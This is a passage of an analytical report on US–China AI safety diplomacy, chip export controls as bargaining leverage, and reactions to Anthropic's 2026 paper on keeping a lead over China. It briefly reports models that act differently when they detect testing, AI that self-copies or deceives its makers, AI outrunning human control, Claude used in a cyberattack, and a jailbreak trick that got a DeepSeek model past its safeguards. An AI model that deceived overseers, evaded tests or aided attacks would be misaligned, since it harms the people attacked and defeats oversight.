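Singapore hosted a second international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, after the one Triolo described in 2025. It produced an updated version of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Yao, Zhang and Zhou Bowen sat on its steering committee with Bengio, Russell and the head of an American industry group for frontier AI companies.

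The contributors called for better tests of AI's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also wanted safeguards for open-weight models and evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A new part of the document covers society's ability to withstand failures that were not prevented. The contributors argued that companies and countries can share much of this research with little loss of competitive advantage, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property.

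The list of contributors is more revealing than the recommendations. It includes staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so a listing need not keep a company out of such work. Anthropic published its paper in favour of tighter chip controls in the same month as the meeting, yet its staff are still listed as contributors alongside Chinese researchers in the version published in July.

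The named contributors include nobody from Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of AI. This is weak evidence that the Entity List kept the two organisations away, since Huawei is also on the Entity List and is among the contributors. Zhipu and the academy may not have been invited. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part, as did researchers from a Chinese state-linked academy, so Chinese experts could work with members of the institutes' network without belonging to it. The named contributors include no US government body.

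### Access to governments

The strongest claim for the influence of unofficial talks comes from an anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting, who told DefenseScoop that without such talks AI would probably not have been on the agreed list at the 2023 Woodside summit. The participant said officials on both sides had needed time to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, and the American members of the group met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. But the participant was judging their own work, and no official has publicly confirmed the account.

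IDAIS had better access to the government in China than in the United States. Its scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but the published summaries record no similar meeting with the US government. If the scientists influenced policy, the effect would probably appear first in Chinese policy.

The later official talks may be an example. In April 2026 the London signatories urged the United States and China to work together against misuse by non-state actors. The next month Bessent said the new official talks were meant to address that danger. The National Committee's delegates had also recommended such talks in October 2025. Yet the Mythos announcement had alarmed officials in the meantime, and Edelman said both countries were already worried about non-state actors. The governments could easily have chosen the same subject without reading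 either document.

The Geneva meeting is the clearest failure. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years by then, but the official delegations still arrived with different expectations. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, without mentioning the chip controls.

Kyle Chan, another China specialist at Brookings, thinks experts cannot make up for a lack of official support. He said in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In March 2024 Chinese officials reportedly welcomed the scientists' red lines on AI that copies itself or deceives its makers, but two months later the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly dismissed such worries.

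## Chip sales to China as a test of bargaining leverage

Washington has eased the chip controls twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 in January 2026, without asking China for a commitment on AI safety either time. The H20 decision apparently helped the United States regain access to Chinese rare earths, which suggests that it can trade relief from the controls for concessions. But Beijing then told its companies not to buy the H20 and strictly limited purchases of the H200, so offering relief may now give Washington less leverage than defenders of the controls assume. Defenders also argue that a long enough American lead would persuade China to accept limits on AI, but this is largely untested.

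### How the controls could produce leverage

The best evidence for exchange leverage is how often China has complained about the chip controls. Xi brought them up at Woodside and in Lima, and his diplomats did so in Geneva. Chinese AI companies and government leaders have repeatedly called them the biggest constraint on the country's AI, according to McGuire. If the United States controls the supply of something China wants this much, it should be able to get something valuable in return for supplying it.

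That works only if Washington is willing to ease the controls. It had ruled this out before the 2024 Geneva talks, so China could not win looser controls by offering concessions. The refusal was in line with traditional US policy. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US law reserves export controls for national security and certain foreign policy aims, and that officials historically never treated them as something to trade away in negotiations. A government that has called a chip dangerous in Chinese hands will also struggle to explain why it is now allowing the sale.

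The leverage the United States gets from its AI lead depends on keeping China far behind, so the chip export controls must stay in place. In return for agreeing to limits, China would get restraint from a stronger rival, but no chips.

Washington can reduce the conflict between the two kinds of leverage by selling older chips and withholding the best ones. The Trump administration has tried this. Its policy is still to deny China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to the Hudson Institute, another think tank. But older chips are worth less to Beijing, so Washington can't expect as much in return.

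### McGuire's case for "maximum pressure"

McGuire has made the fullest case for lead leverage. He thinks an effective agreement on AI safety is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking its word. In his essay, McGuire considers three ways to change this:

1. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps any agreement and does not use its new AI against the United States.
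2. Washington could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls to make the American lead as long as possible.
3. Washington could leave the controls as they are and wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities.

He prefers maximum pressure, alongside a dialogue on safety. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then see American AI as a serious threat and would welcome a deal that put even modest limits on it. He expects China would also comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

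In a debate with Mallaby, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire explained why the lead could grow so much. Even on generous assumptions, he expected Huawei to make only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, according to Huawei's own plans, would be seventeen times worse in two years. The compute needed to train a leading model keeps growing, and McGuire thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips at home to train one in a reasonable time.

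Mallaby replied that the lead was only three to six months, and that a country could make up for this by adopting AI faster. McGuire accepted that this might be true of a short lead, but not of one of eighteen to twenty-four months.

A growing gap in chips may not produce an equal gap in models, however. McGuire acknowledged that Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. As American models improve, so does the material that Chinese developers can copy. He still expected the gap to widen and saw distillation as another reason to tighten the rest of the controls.

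A long lead could also make Washington less willing to negotiate. McGuire's deal requires the United States to accept some limits on its own AI, and a country two years ahead has less reason to do so than one eight months ahead. In September 2026, Trump was already citing American leadership as a reason to avoid guardrails. A lead therefore helps secure a deal only if the leading country also fears something it can't prevent alone, such as terrorists using a Chinese model.

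McGuire's main historical example doesn't support his choice very well either. He notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that nine months later their governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This suggests that a shared fright can produce agreements, which better fits his option of waiting for a crisis. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons in 1962, and the Soviet Union responded by building more. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up.

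Estimates of the gap between the US and China differ so much that it is hard to check whether China has been more willing to accept limits when it was further behind. Fortune (2025) reported in August that experts put the American lead in AI and semiconductors at one to two years at most. McGuire could also argue that nobody has tried his policy, since Washington has left large loopholes and sold China some of the chips he would withhold.

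### A bargaining example with invented numbers

A simple example shows when China and the United States could trade chips for safety. The numbers are invented and measure only how much each government values an outcome.

Suppose China would gain 10 points from buying advanced American chips. In return, it would have to test every powerful model for dangerous uses before release and block those that failed, and it would lose 6 points by doing so. The United States would gain 8 points from this commitment and lose 5 by selling the chips. Both governments would gain overall, so a deal is possible. Each of the other rows in the table changes one part of this scenario.

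| Situation | Result for China | Result for the US | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers chips for the commitment | 10 − 6 = +4 | 8 − 5 = +3 | Both accept |
| Washington wants the commitment but won't discuss chips | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 − 0 = +8 | China refuses |
| Washington has already sold the chips for something else | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 − 0 = +8 | China refuses |
| China makes good chips itself, so imports add only 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 8 − 5 = +3 | China refuses |
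| Beijing sees an even chance of a new ban, which halves the chips' value | 5 − 6 = −1 | 8 − 5 = +3 | China refuses |
| Washington sees an even chance that China will cheat | 10 − 6 = +4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | The US refuses |

A deal requires each country to value what it gets more than what it gives up, with China getting the chips and the United States getting China's commitment. McGuire's doubts about verification matter because they make any Chinese promise worth less to the United States.

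If Washington has already agreed to sell chips in exchange for something other than a safety commitment, it can still threaten to stop future sales to get one. But Beijing could then withdraw whatever it gave in return. If it had resumed mineral exports, for example, it could cut them off again, and Washington would have to decide whether the safety commitment was worth losing them.

China might also decide to test its models for its own reasons. It would then give up nothing by committing to tests, and Washington would not need to offer chips in return. Trading chips for safety commitments is therefore useful only for commitments that China would not make otherwise.

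### The H20 and rare earths in 2025

The Commerce Department banned exports of the H20 in April 2025, during a trade war. For about two months that spring, China severely restricted its exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which disrupted American carmakers, robotics companies and defence manufacturers. The two sides held trade talks in Geneva in May, a year after the AI talks there. But Beijing then put pressure on Washington by delaying export licences, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Trump said that China agreed in London in June to resume the exports.

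The United States agreed in return to lift some of its export controls, but officials changed their account of the H20's role. Bessent told Congress in June that the agreement was not a "quid pro quo". When asked whether the administration would ease controls on advanced chips, he said it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20. In July, when the administration said it would license the H20 again, he called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," The Japan Times reported.

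If Bessent and Lutnick were right in July, Washington successfully used chip sales as leverage, but to get minerals. Neither man mentioned AI safety as part of the deal. It is unclear from their accounts how much the H20 mattered, because the June agreement covered other export controls too. Washington also may not have gained much overall, since it agreed to allow sales of a chip it had banned in April in return for minerals that China had begun withholding at about the same time.

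There is less evidence that China asked for the H20 in particular. In a letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quote Bessent as saying of the trade talks, "We had things they wanted", but he was defending a deal he had helped to negotiate. The Democrats objected that the deal sent "a dangerous signal that critical guardrails are up for negotiation". The deal may also have shown Beijing that it could get relief from the controls in return for minerals. Beijing would probably rather supply minerals than accept limits on its AI models.

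In August, the administration added a condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China, but it again asked nothing of China on AI safety. Bessent said the money would go towards the national debt and suggested extending the arrangement to other industries, according to another Fortune (2025) report.

Beijing then told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia sold none after the reversal and stopped making the chip, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Before the ban, Chinese customers had bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, and DeepSeek had designed its models to run well on them.

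According to the commentary, Beijing had learned from the ban not to depend on American chips. If Chinese companies built good models with the chips Washington still allowed, Washington might ban those too. On this account, the ban gave Washington something to trade but also made it less valuable to China, much as the risk of a new ban does in the example.

### The H200 in 2026

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* recounts that Sullivan called the decision "nuts" because he thought it gave away an American advantage. The commentary was more sympathetic to Trump, but it relied on the view that AI progress had levelled off, which Anthropic's Mythos model undermined within months.

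The rule that followed in January 2026 ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applied to chips with a total performance score below 21,000, more than four times the threshold in the 2023 rule, and with limited memory speed. Officials would consider each application separately if the exporter could show that:

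- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own chips.
- Making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be at most half of what American customers had received.
- The sale did not break existing rules on military and other banned users, and the buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
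- An independent American laboratory had checked that the chips performed as described.

The United States also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China.

None of these terms required a commitment from the Chinese government, and none concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train. The laboratory tested chips, not AI systems. Screening remote users came closest to a safety measure, since it could keep some dangerous customers from using the chips. The US government could have gone further without China's agreement, for instance by licensing sales only to companies that tested whether their models could help people make biological weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, instead said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of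 Industry and Security.

China again showed little interest. On the day Washington published the new policy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Brookings reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that none had bought an H200 by mid-May. After meeting Xi that month, Trump said the Chinese "want to try and develop their own". His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls had not been a major topic at the summit. If so, Beijing was pressing the issue less than it had in Geneva two years earlier.

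In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out that Beijing could use its own rules as leverage by approving some imports and blocking others, or by making companies buy Chinese chips as well. Beijing began approving imports selectively over the summer. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), it was preparing in July to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

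The first H200 deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington was thought to allow each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside mainland China. So Chinese companies could use some American computing power without American chips crowding Chinese ones out of the home market.

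AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, despite demand from Chinese technology companies. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in one quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) noted that Nvidia also left such sales out of its next forecast.

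Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips. But a safety commitment would have to come from Beijing, which seems to value an independent chip industry more than faster progress for those companies. Brookings compares this to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese competitor improved. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, though its push for self-sufficiency suggests this was not the main reason.

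The H200 is therefore a poor thing to offer Beijing in return for safety commitments. Other relief from the controls could still be worth something to Beijing. Blackwell chips would help Chinese companies more, and better chip-making machines would help China become self-sufficient, which Beijing says it wants. Washington has not eased the controls on those machines, so the two chip decisions don't show what China would offer in return for them. But selling the machines would also do the most lasting damage to the American lead.

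The H200 decision might have helped bring about the AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in May, if only by improving the mood. But there is no sign that Washington made it in exchange for the dialogue. Beijing had blocked purchases for four months by then, and Greer gave chips little importance in his account of the summit.

### The 2026 debate on chips for safety

Mallaby once supported the controls, but in 2026 he suggested that Washington consider trading chips for safety. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), he explained that he changed his mind after Chinese companies produced strong models despite the controls and after he visited China for eight days. He had expected little interest in AI safety there, but people kept bringing it up in about thirty conversations. His Chinese translator warned him not to make too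 much of this, saying the Communist Party mostly wanted to speed up.

Mallaby wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as the United States reviews new medicines. He also wants them to stop companies from releasing powerful open-weight models, which criminals could download and alter. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the chip controls for nothing, but that loosening them as a "sweetener" for such a deal would be "a trade worth considering". He thought talks could begin while the controls remained, and he wasn't sure China would agree to a deal.

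Mallaby's argument has a weakness as a bargaining strategy. He says the controls have left China only about six months behind, so he thinks Washington would lose little by lifting them. But if they do so little, Beijing should not concede much in return. Mallaby could answer that the controls have badly disrupted some important Chinese companies and that Beijing resents them as an act of aggression. Lifting the controls might then be worth more to China than their effect on its AI models suggests.

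Chatham House, a British think tank, also doubts that the controls have lasting value. Its commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get round them and developers are learning to do more with less compute. It adds that spreading AI through society has become more important, so the race is no longer only about building the best model first. It recommends adding other limits, such as rules on who can use advanced models through the cloud. Despite its title, the commentary does not discuss trading the controls for a safety agreement.

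If Chatham House is right that the controls are becoming less effective, Washington should trade them soon or not at all. McGuire expects them to become more effective, because leading models need more compute every year. On his view, relief from the controls will become more valuable to China, and Washington would be foolish to trade it away now. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 supports Chatham House's view, although it is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of how much Chinese developers need compute.

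Access to rented computing power might be easier to bargain with than chips. In his debate with Mallaby, McGuire said that stopping chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. An American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at once. That speed would help Washington enforce a safety agreement, but it would also give Beijing even more reason to fear a sudden ban. McGuire wants to close off remote access anyway, and the November 2026 rule was a step in that direction.

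Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety. He does not spell out his reasons, but his alternative suggests he thinks such a trade is unnecessary. He wants talks limited to extreme risks that both countries already have an interest in managing, so neither would need concessions from the other to take part. They could compare how they search for dangerous behaviour in models, for example, without revealing sensitive details.

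MacCarthy and Schonander develop a similar idea in more detail. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures because it thinks them wise, rather than in return for a promise from the other. This would protect the talks from quarrels over chips, but it can produce only measures that each government already wants or comes to want. The main reason to consider a trade is to obtain burdensome commitments that a government wouldn't otherwise make.

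The disagreement matters most for open-weight models. Mallaby thinks China must stop releasing its most powerful ones, because nobody can recall a model that a criminal has downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should not use the safety talks to press for this. Chinese companies rely on open models to win users around the world, so Beijing would see the demand as a way to hold them back. The United States also encourages its own companies to release such models. Of all the commitments in this debate, this one is most likely to require a US concession in return, and Washington would have to accept the same limit.

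Mallaby also made a broader criticism, close to the charge against the security framing. He argued in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that in 2022 Washington had to choose between trying to keep advanced AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. By denying China chips, he argued, Washington gave up the chance of Chinese help.

McGuire called this a fair point and said that many people, especially in the AI safety community, had thought it through. The Biden administration had considered it too, and decided that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping a large American lead, and that Beijing would not cooperate in good faith anyway. If he remembers correctly, officials knew that the controls might make China less willing to cooperate, but thought they had little to lose.

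He did not think this ruled out all cooperation. During the Cold War, he said, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on devices that stop anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Although the two governments had aimed their weapons at each other, both wanted to keep them from thieves and rogue officers.

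## Anthropic's May 2026 paper on leading China

On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing for his summit with Xi, Anthropic published a paper on how the United States could build and keep a long lead over China in AI. It is the clearest case of a safety-focused organisation using the security framing. Anthropic supports safety talks with China and claims they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, but it gives no evidence for this. The two governments still agreed that week to hold official talks, but they had been moving towards an agreement before the paper appeared, so this is weak evidence about its effect on trust.

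### From chips to a two-year lead

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting advantage in AI, because most improvements in AI for more than a decade have come from using more compute. Companies with more compute can also run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and AI models increasingly help with that research.

Anthropic claims only that American models are "at least several months" ahead, although on this reasoning China should already be far behind. Like McGuire, it estimates that Huawei's output will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and it expects that share to fall to 2 percent in 2027. It says the gap in models is not wider because Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling or renting restricted chips and by distilling American models, often through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

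If Washington blocked both routes, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. The paper describes two versions of that year:

- *A commanding lead.* China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set the rules for AI, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.
- *A close race.* Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI around the world.

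Anthropic considers it a danger in itself for the Chinese Communist Party to have the best AI. It points to facial recognition and surveillance in Xinjiang, and to the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It says its concern is with the party, not the Chinese people.

The paper's safety argument is that a close race would mean less testing and slower regulation in both countries. The accompanying figures focus on Chinese developers' practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

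These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a close race made anyone careless. To show this, Anthropic would need to compare how developers behaved when their rivals were near and when they were far behind. A long lead over China would also leave American companies competing with one another, since several American labs are still at the frontier in the paper's better scenario.

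### The evidence on engagement

Anthropic spends two short paragraphs on safety talks. It says that some risks require the two countries to engage, and that it supports dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible". It asserts that engagement is most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage, because a lead increases American influence over AI safety in China. It cites no earlier negotiation or Chinese official, and it does not compare periods when the American lead was larger with periods when it was smaller.

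Anthropic says that more and more researchers in China's labs and policy circles are concerned about AI safety. This counts slightly against the claim, because they became concerned while Chinese models were, by the company's account, close behind American ones.

Bessent offered better support on the day the paper came out. He told CNBC that China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). But he was the main American official in the planned talks and had an obvious interest in presenting them as a product of American strength. Chinese experts had been calling for official talks since at least January, before Anthropic's Mythos model made the American lead so visible.

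### From the 2017 warning to the pacing essays

Amodei warned against a US–China race in 2017, but by late 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to win a clear lead. The Cairo Review presents this as a reversal.

Schneider (2025) asked Amodei in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* how someone who had warned about races came to support export controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He was still concerned about a race and worried that the two countries might be evenly matched. His position is consistent, but it depends on the controls giving the United States a long lead. If they don't, the United States will be in the close race he fears, and the controls will have given the Chinese government another grievance.

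In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere in the world in which owners based in China held a majority. Chhabra (2025), its head of national security, explained why in his Senate testimony that December, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said that Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get American AI while remaining subject to laws that could make them share data with the Chinese state. He also did not want American models to help Chinese AI products win customers abroad.

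Anthropic had a more direct reason for alarm. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 the company had caught hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring them. Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself.

Chhabra, who had co-led the Biden administration's delegation in Geneva, also criticised that administration for acting too slowly to extend the American lead. He wanted the country to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the same words Sullivan had used about chips in 2022. In this case the government seems to have influenced the safety-focused company, which hired one of the policy's architects and adopted the policy's language. A Chinese diplomat who had faced Chhabra in Geneva could reasonably wonder how far Anthropic's aims differed from Washington's.

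He proposed voluntary safety standards for America's allies and partners, but no safety talks with China. The May paper was therefore more open to dialogue than the testimony, though it recommended much the same controls.

Amodei published several more essays in 2026. In January he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In June he again called for a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls.

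Amodei's priorities changed further in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and might outrun people's ability to control it. In May, Anthropic had treated this acceleration as a reason to secure the American lead quickly, but Amodei now also saw it as a reason for American companies to slow down.

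Under his plan, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In May, Anthropic had attached the same condition to safety talks.

Amodei held to his position on chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". He now argued that if the controls hold China back, American companies can slow down without losing their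 lead.

Critics attacked the essay from both sides. Some thought it too soft, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America could not stop alone, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.

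Amodei released a second part in November, in which he disclosed a training delay and called for more guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December Amodei said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

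That condition is very hard to meet. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has said that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties, and that training runs are easier to hide. Amodei's position therefore depends more on Chinese cooperation than it did in 2024, but he still asks for the measures that Beijing most resents.

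### Objections to the paper

Triolo's objection is the most relevant to the talks. He wrote in a May 2026 Substack post, which Domino Theory quotes, that Anthropic does not explain how deeper work on safety could continue despite the diplomatic results of "sharper competitive denial". He also objects to the paper's language. Chinese engineers have less reason to discuss testing methods with Anthropic's staff if the company attributes their work to theft and loopholes.

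The paper does not answer Triolo directly, but it implies, much as Edelman does, that Beijing will cooperate out of self-interest, whatever it thinks of American motives. The Singapore exchange that month, which had contributors from both Anthropic and Chinese companies, is also slight evidence against Triolo's view. But a list of research priorities requires less trust than sharing unpublished test results, where his prediction is most likely to come true.

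In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of the paper's assumptions. He objected most strongly to its timetable. He argued that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so a new model will not transform the military balance in weeks. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more, including the risk that they push China to build its own chip industry.

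AI has advanced quickly since Ding wrote, which weakens his joke that transformative AI is always two years away. His point about adoption doesn't depend on how fast AI advances, because an army can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. He also points out that China has been slower than the United States to adopt some technologies, such as cloud computing, which its businesses use at half the American rate. This slower adoption makes the paper's second scenario less likely.

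Ding says that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments come to rely on checks built into the chips. Such checks could show how a chip was being used, but would help little if China used only its own chips and had not agreed to include the checks. He allows that the controls may be justified despite this, and asks only that Anthropic acknowledge the drawback. Anthropic does not do so in the paper. It discusses and rejects the worry that the controls will speed up China's chip industry, but never considers whether they might make Beijing less cooperative.

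In ChinAI, Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors reduces the danger under some conditions. This finding only weakly supports his argument, because it concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a related criticism, that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself in response. The controls fit this pattern well, because a Chinese official can see what Anthropic calls a defence against repression and cyberattacks as a plan to keep China permanently weaker.

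Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded to Anthropic in several commentaries, first published on the Chinese social network WeChat. The May commentary mentions the paper only briefly, as one sign of American pressure for tighter controls, alongside a White House memo on distillation and a bill in Congress. It calls chips the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity in the AI dialogue. The researchers still welcome the talks and describe AI safety as a shared national security concern. They object to security framing that treats China as the danger, but not to discussing terrorists and criminals in security terms.

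In June, Fudan University's commentary *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) questioned Anthropic's motives. It argues that the mandatory tests Amodei wants would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, and that his support for export controls could repair the company's relations with the Trump administration. It notes that Amodei would ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, leaving governments free to use them against other countries. It also points out that alignment with Washington did not protect the company. The day after Amodei's June essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone.

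Anthropic can answer that it gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned customers, and Chhabra told the Senate that the company had put national security ahead of near-term profit. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic also competes with Chinese models. Neither side can prove Anthropic's motives, but Chinese readers who share Fudan's suspicion have a reason to discount its warnings about safety as well as its views on China.

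### The paper and the official talks

Bessent announced the official talks on the day Anthropic published its paper, and China's foreign ministry confirmed them five days later. The ministry said the two leaders had agreed on the dialogue during Trump's visit, which ended on 15 May. Chinese officials had almost no time to read and respond to the paper before the visit ended.

The preparations had begun weeks earlier. An American group that visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April found a basis for dialogue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, and the press was already reporting that AI was on the summit's agenda. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the governments were considering official talks. Two days later, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cited the security concerns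 about Mythos as a reason to start them. Anthropic probably did more to bring about the talks by building Mythos than to endanger them by publishing the paper.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the paper's timing was no coincidence. If Anthropic chose the date on purpose, it probably wanted to discourage Trump from giving up chip controls at the summit.

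The agreement shows that a hostile paper by a leading American AI company did not make Beijing abandon talks it already wanted. It does not show whether the paper made Chinese delegates more guarded, or whether they would have agreed to more without the paper. The agreement also does not support Anthropic's claim about engagement, because Washington was ahead not only in May 2026 but also in 2024 and 2025, when the official talks achieved little and then stopped.

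The reaction to Amodei's September essay is a somewhat better test, because Beijing had time to respond before the next summit. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America sought technological hegemony, Stan reported. This is direct evidence that at least one Chinese ministry read a safety advocate's proposal about AI safety as part of containment. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. But Beijing did not use the essay as a reason to stop talking, and later that month the two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue.

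Any damage to relations between researchers would be harder to see. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a widely shared post in September that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He mainly feared that a few companies would keep the best models for a small minority, so his distrust may stem as much from Anthropic's closed models as from its views on chips.

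The measures that Anthropic recommends could also do more harm than the paper itself. After the May summit, Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi* warned that Beijing could present any tightening of technology controls as a breach of the "strategic stability" the two leaders had agreed to. In November Washington adopted one such measure, the rule on remote access to chips. Chhabra and the May paper had both called for action on remote access, although McGuire and others wanted it too. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI.

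## The return of official talks in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to revive official talks on AI, and their officials held a first exchange in New York that September. The best explanation is that Washington, the less willing side since January 2025, changed its position because new AI models could find serious software flaws. The main chip controls were still in force, so they did not prevent the talks. But Washington had already eased some of them, and Beijing had wanted talks anyway, so the return to talks is weak evidence that the controls gave Washington leverage. Both governments promised another round for November, but as of late that month there were no reports that it had taken place.

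### The May summit and a slow summer

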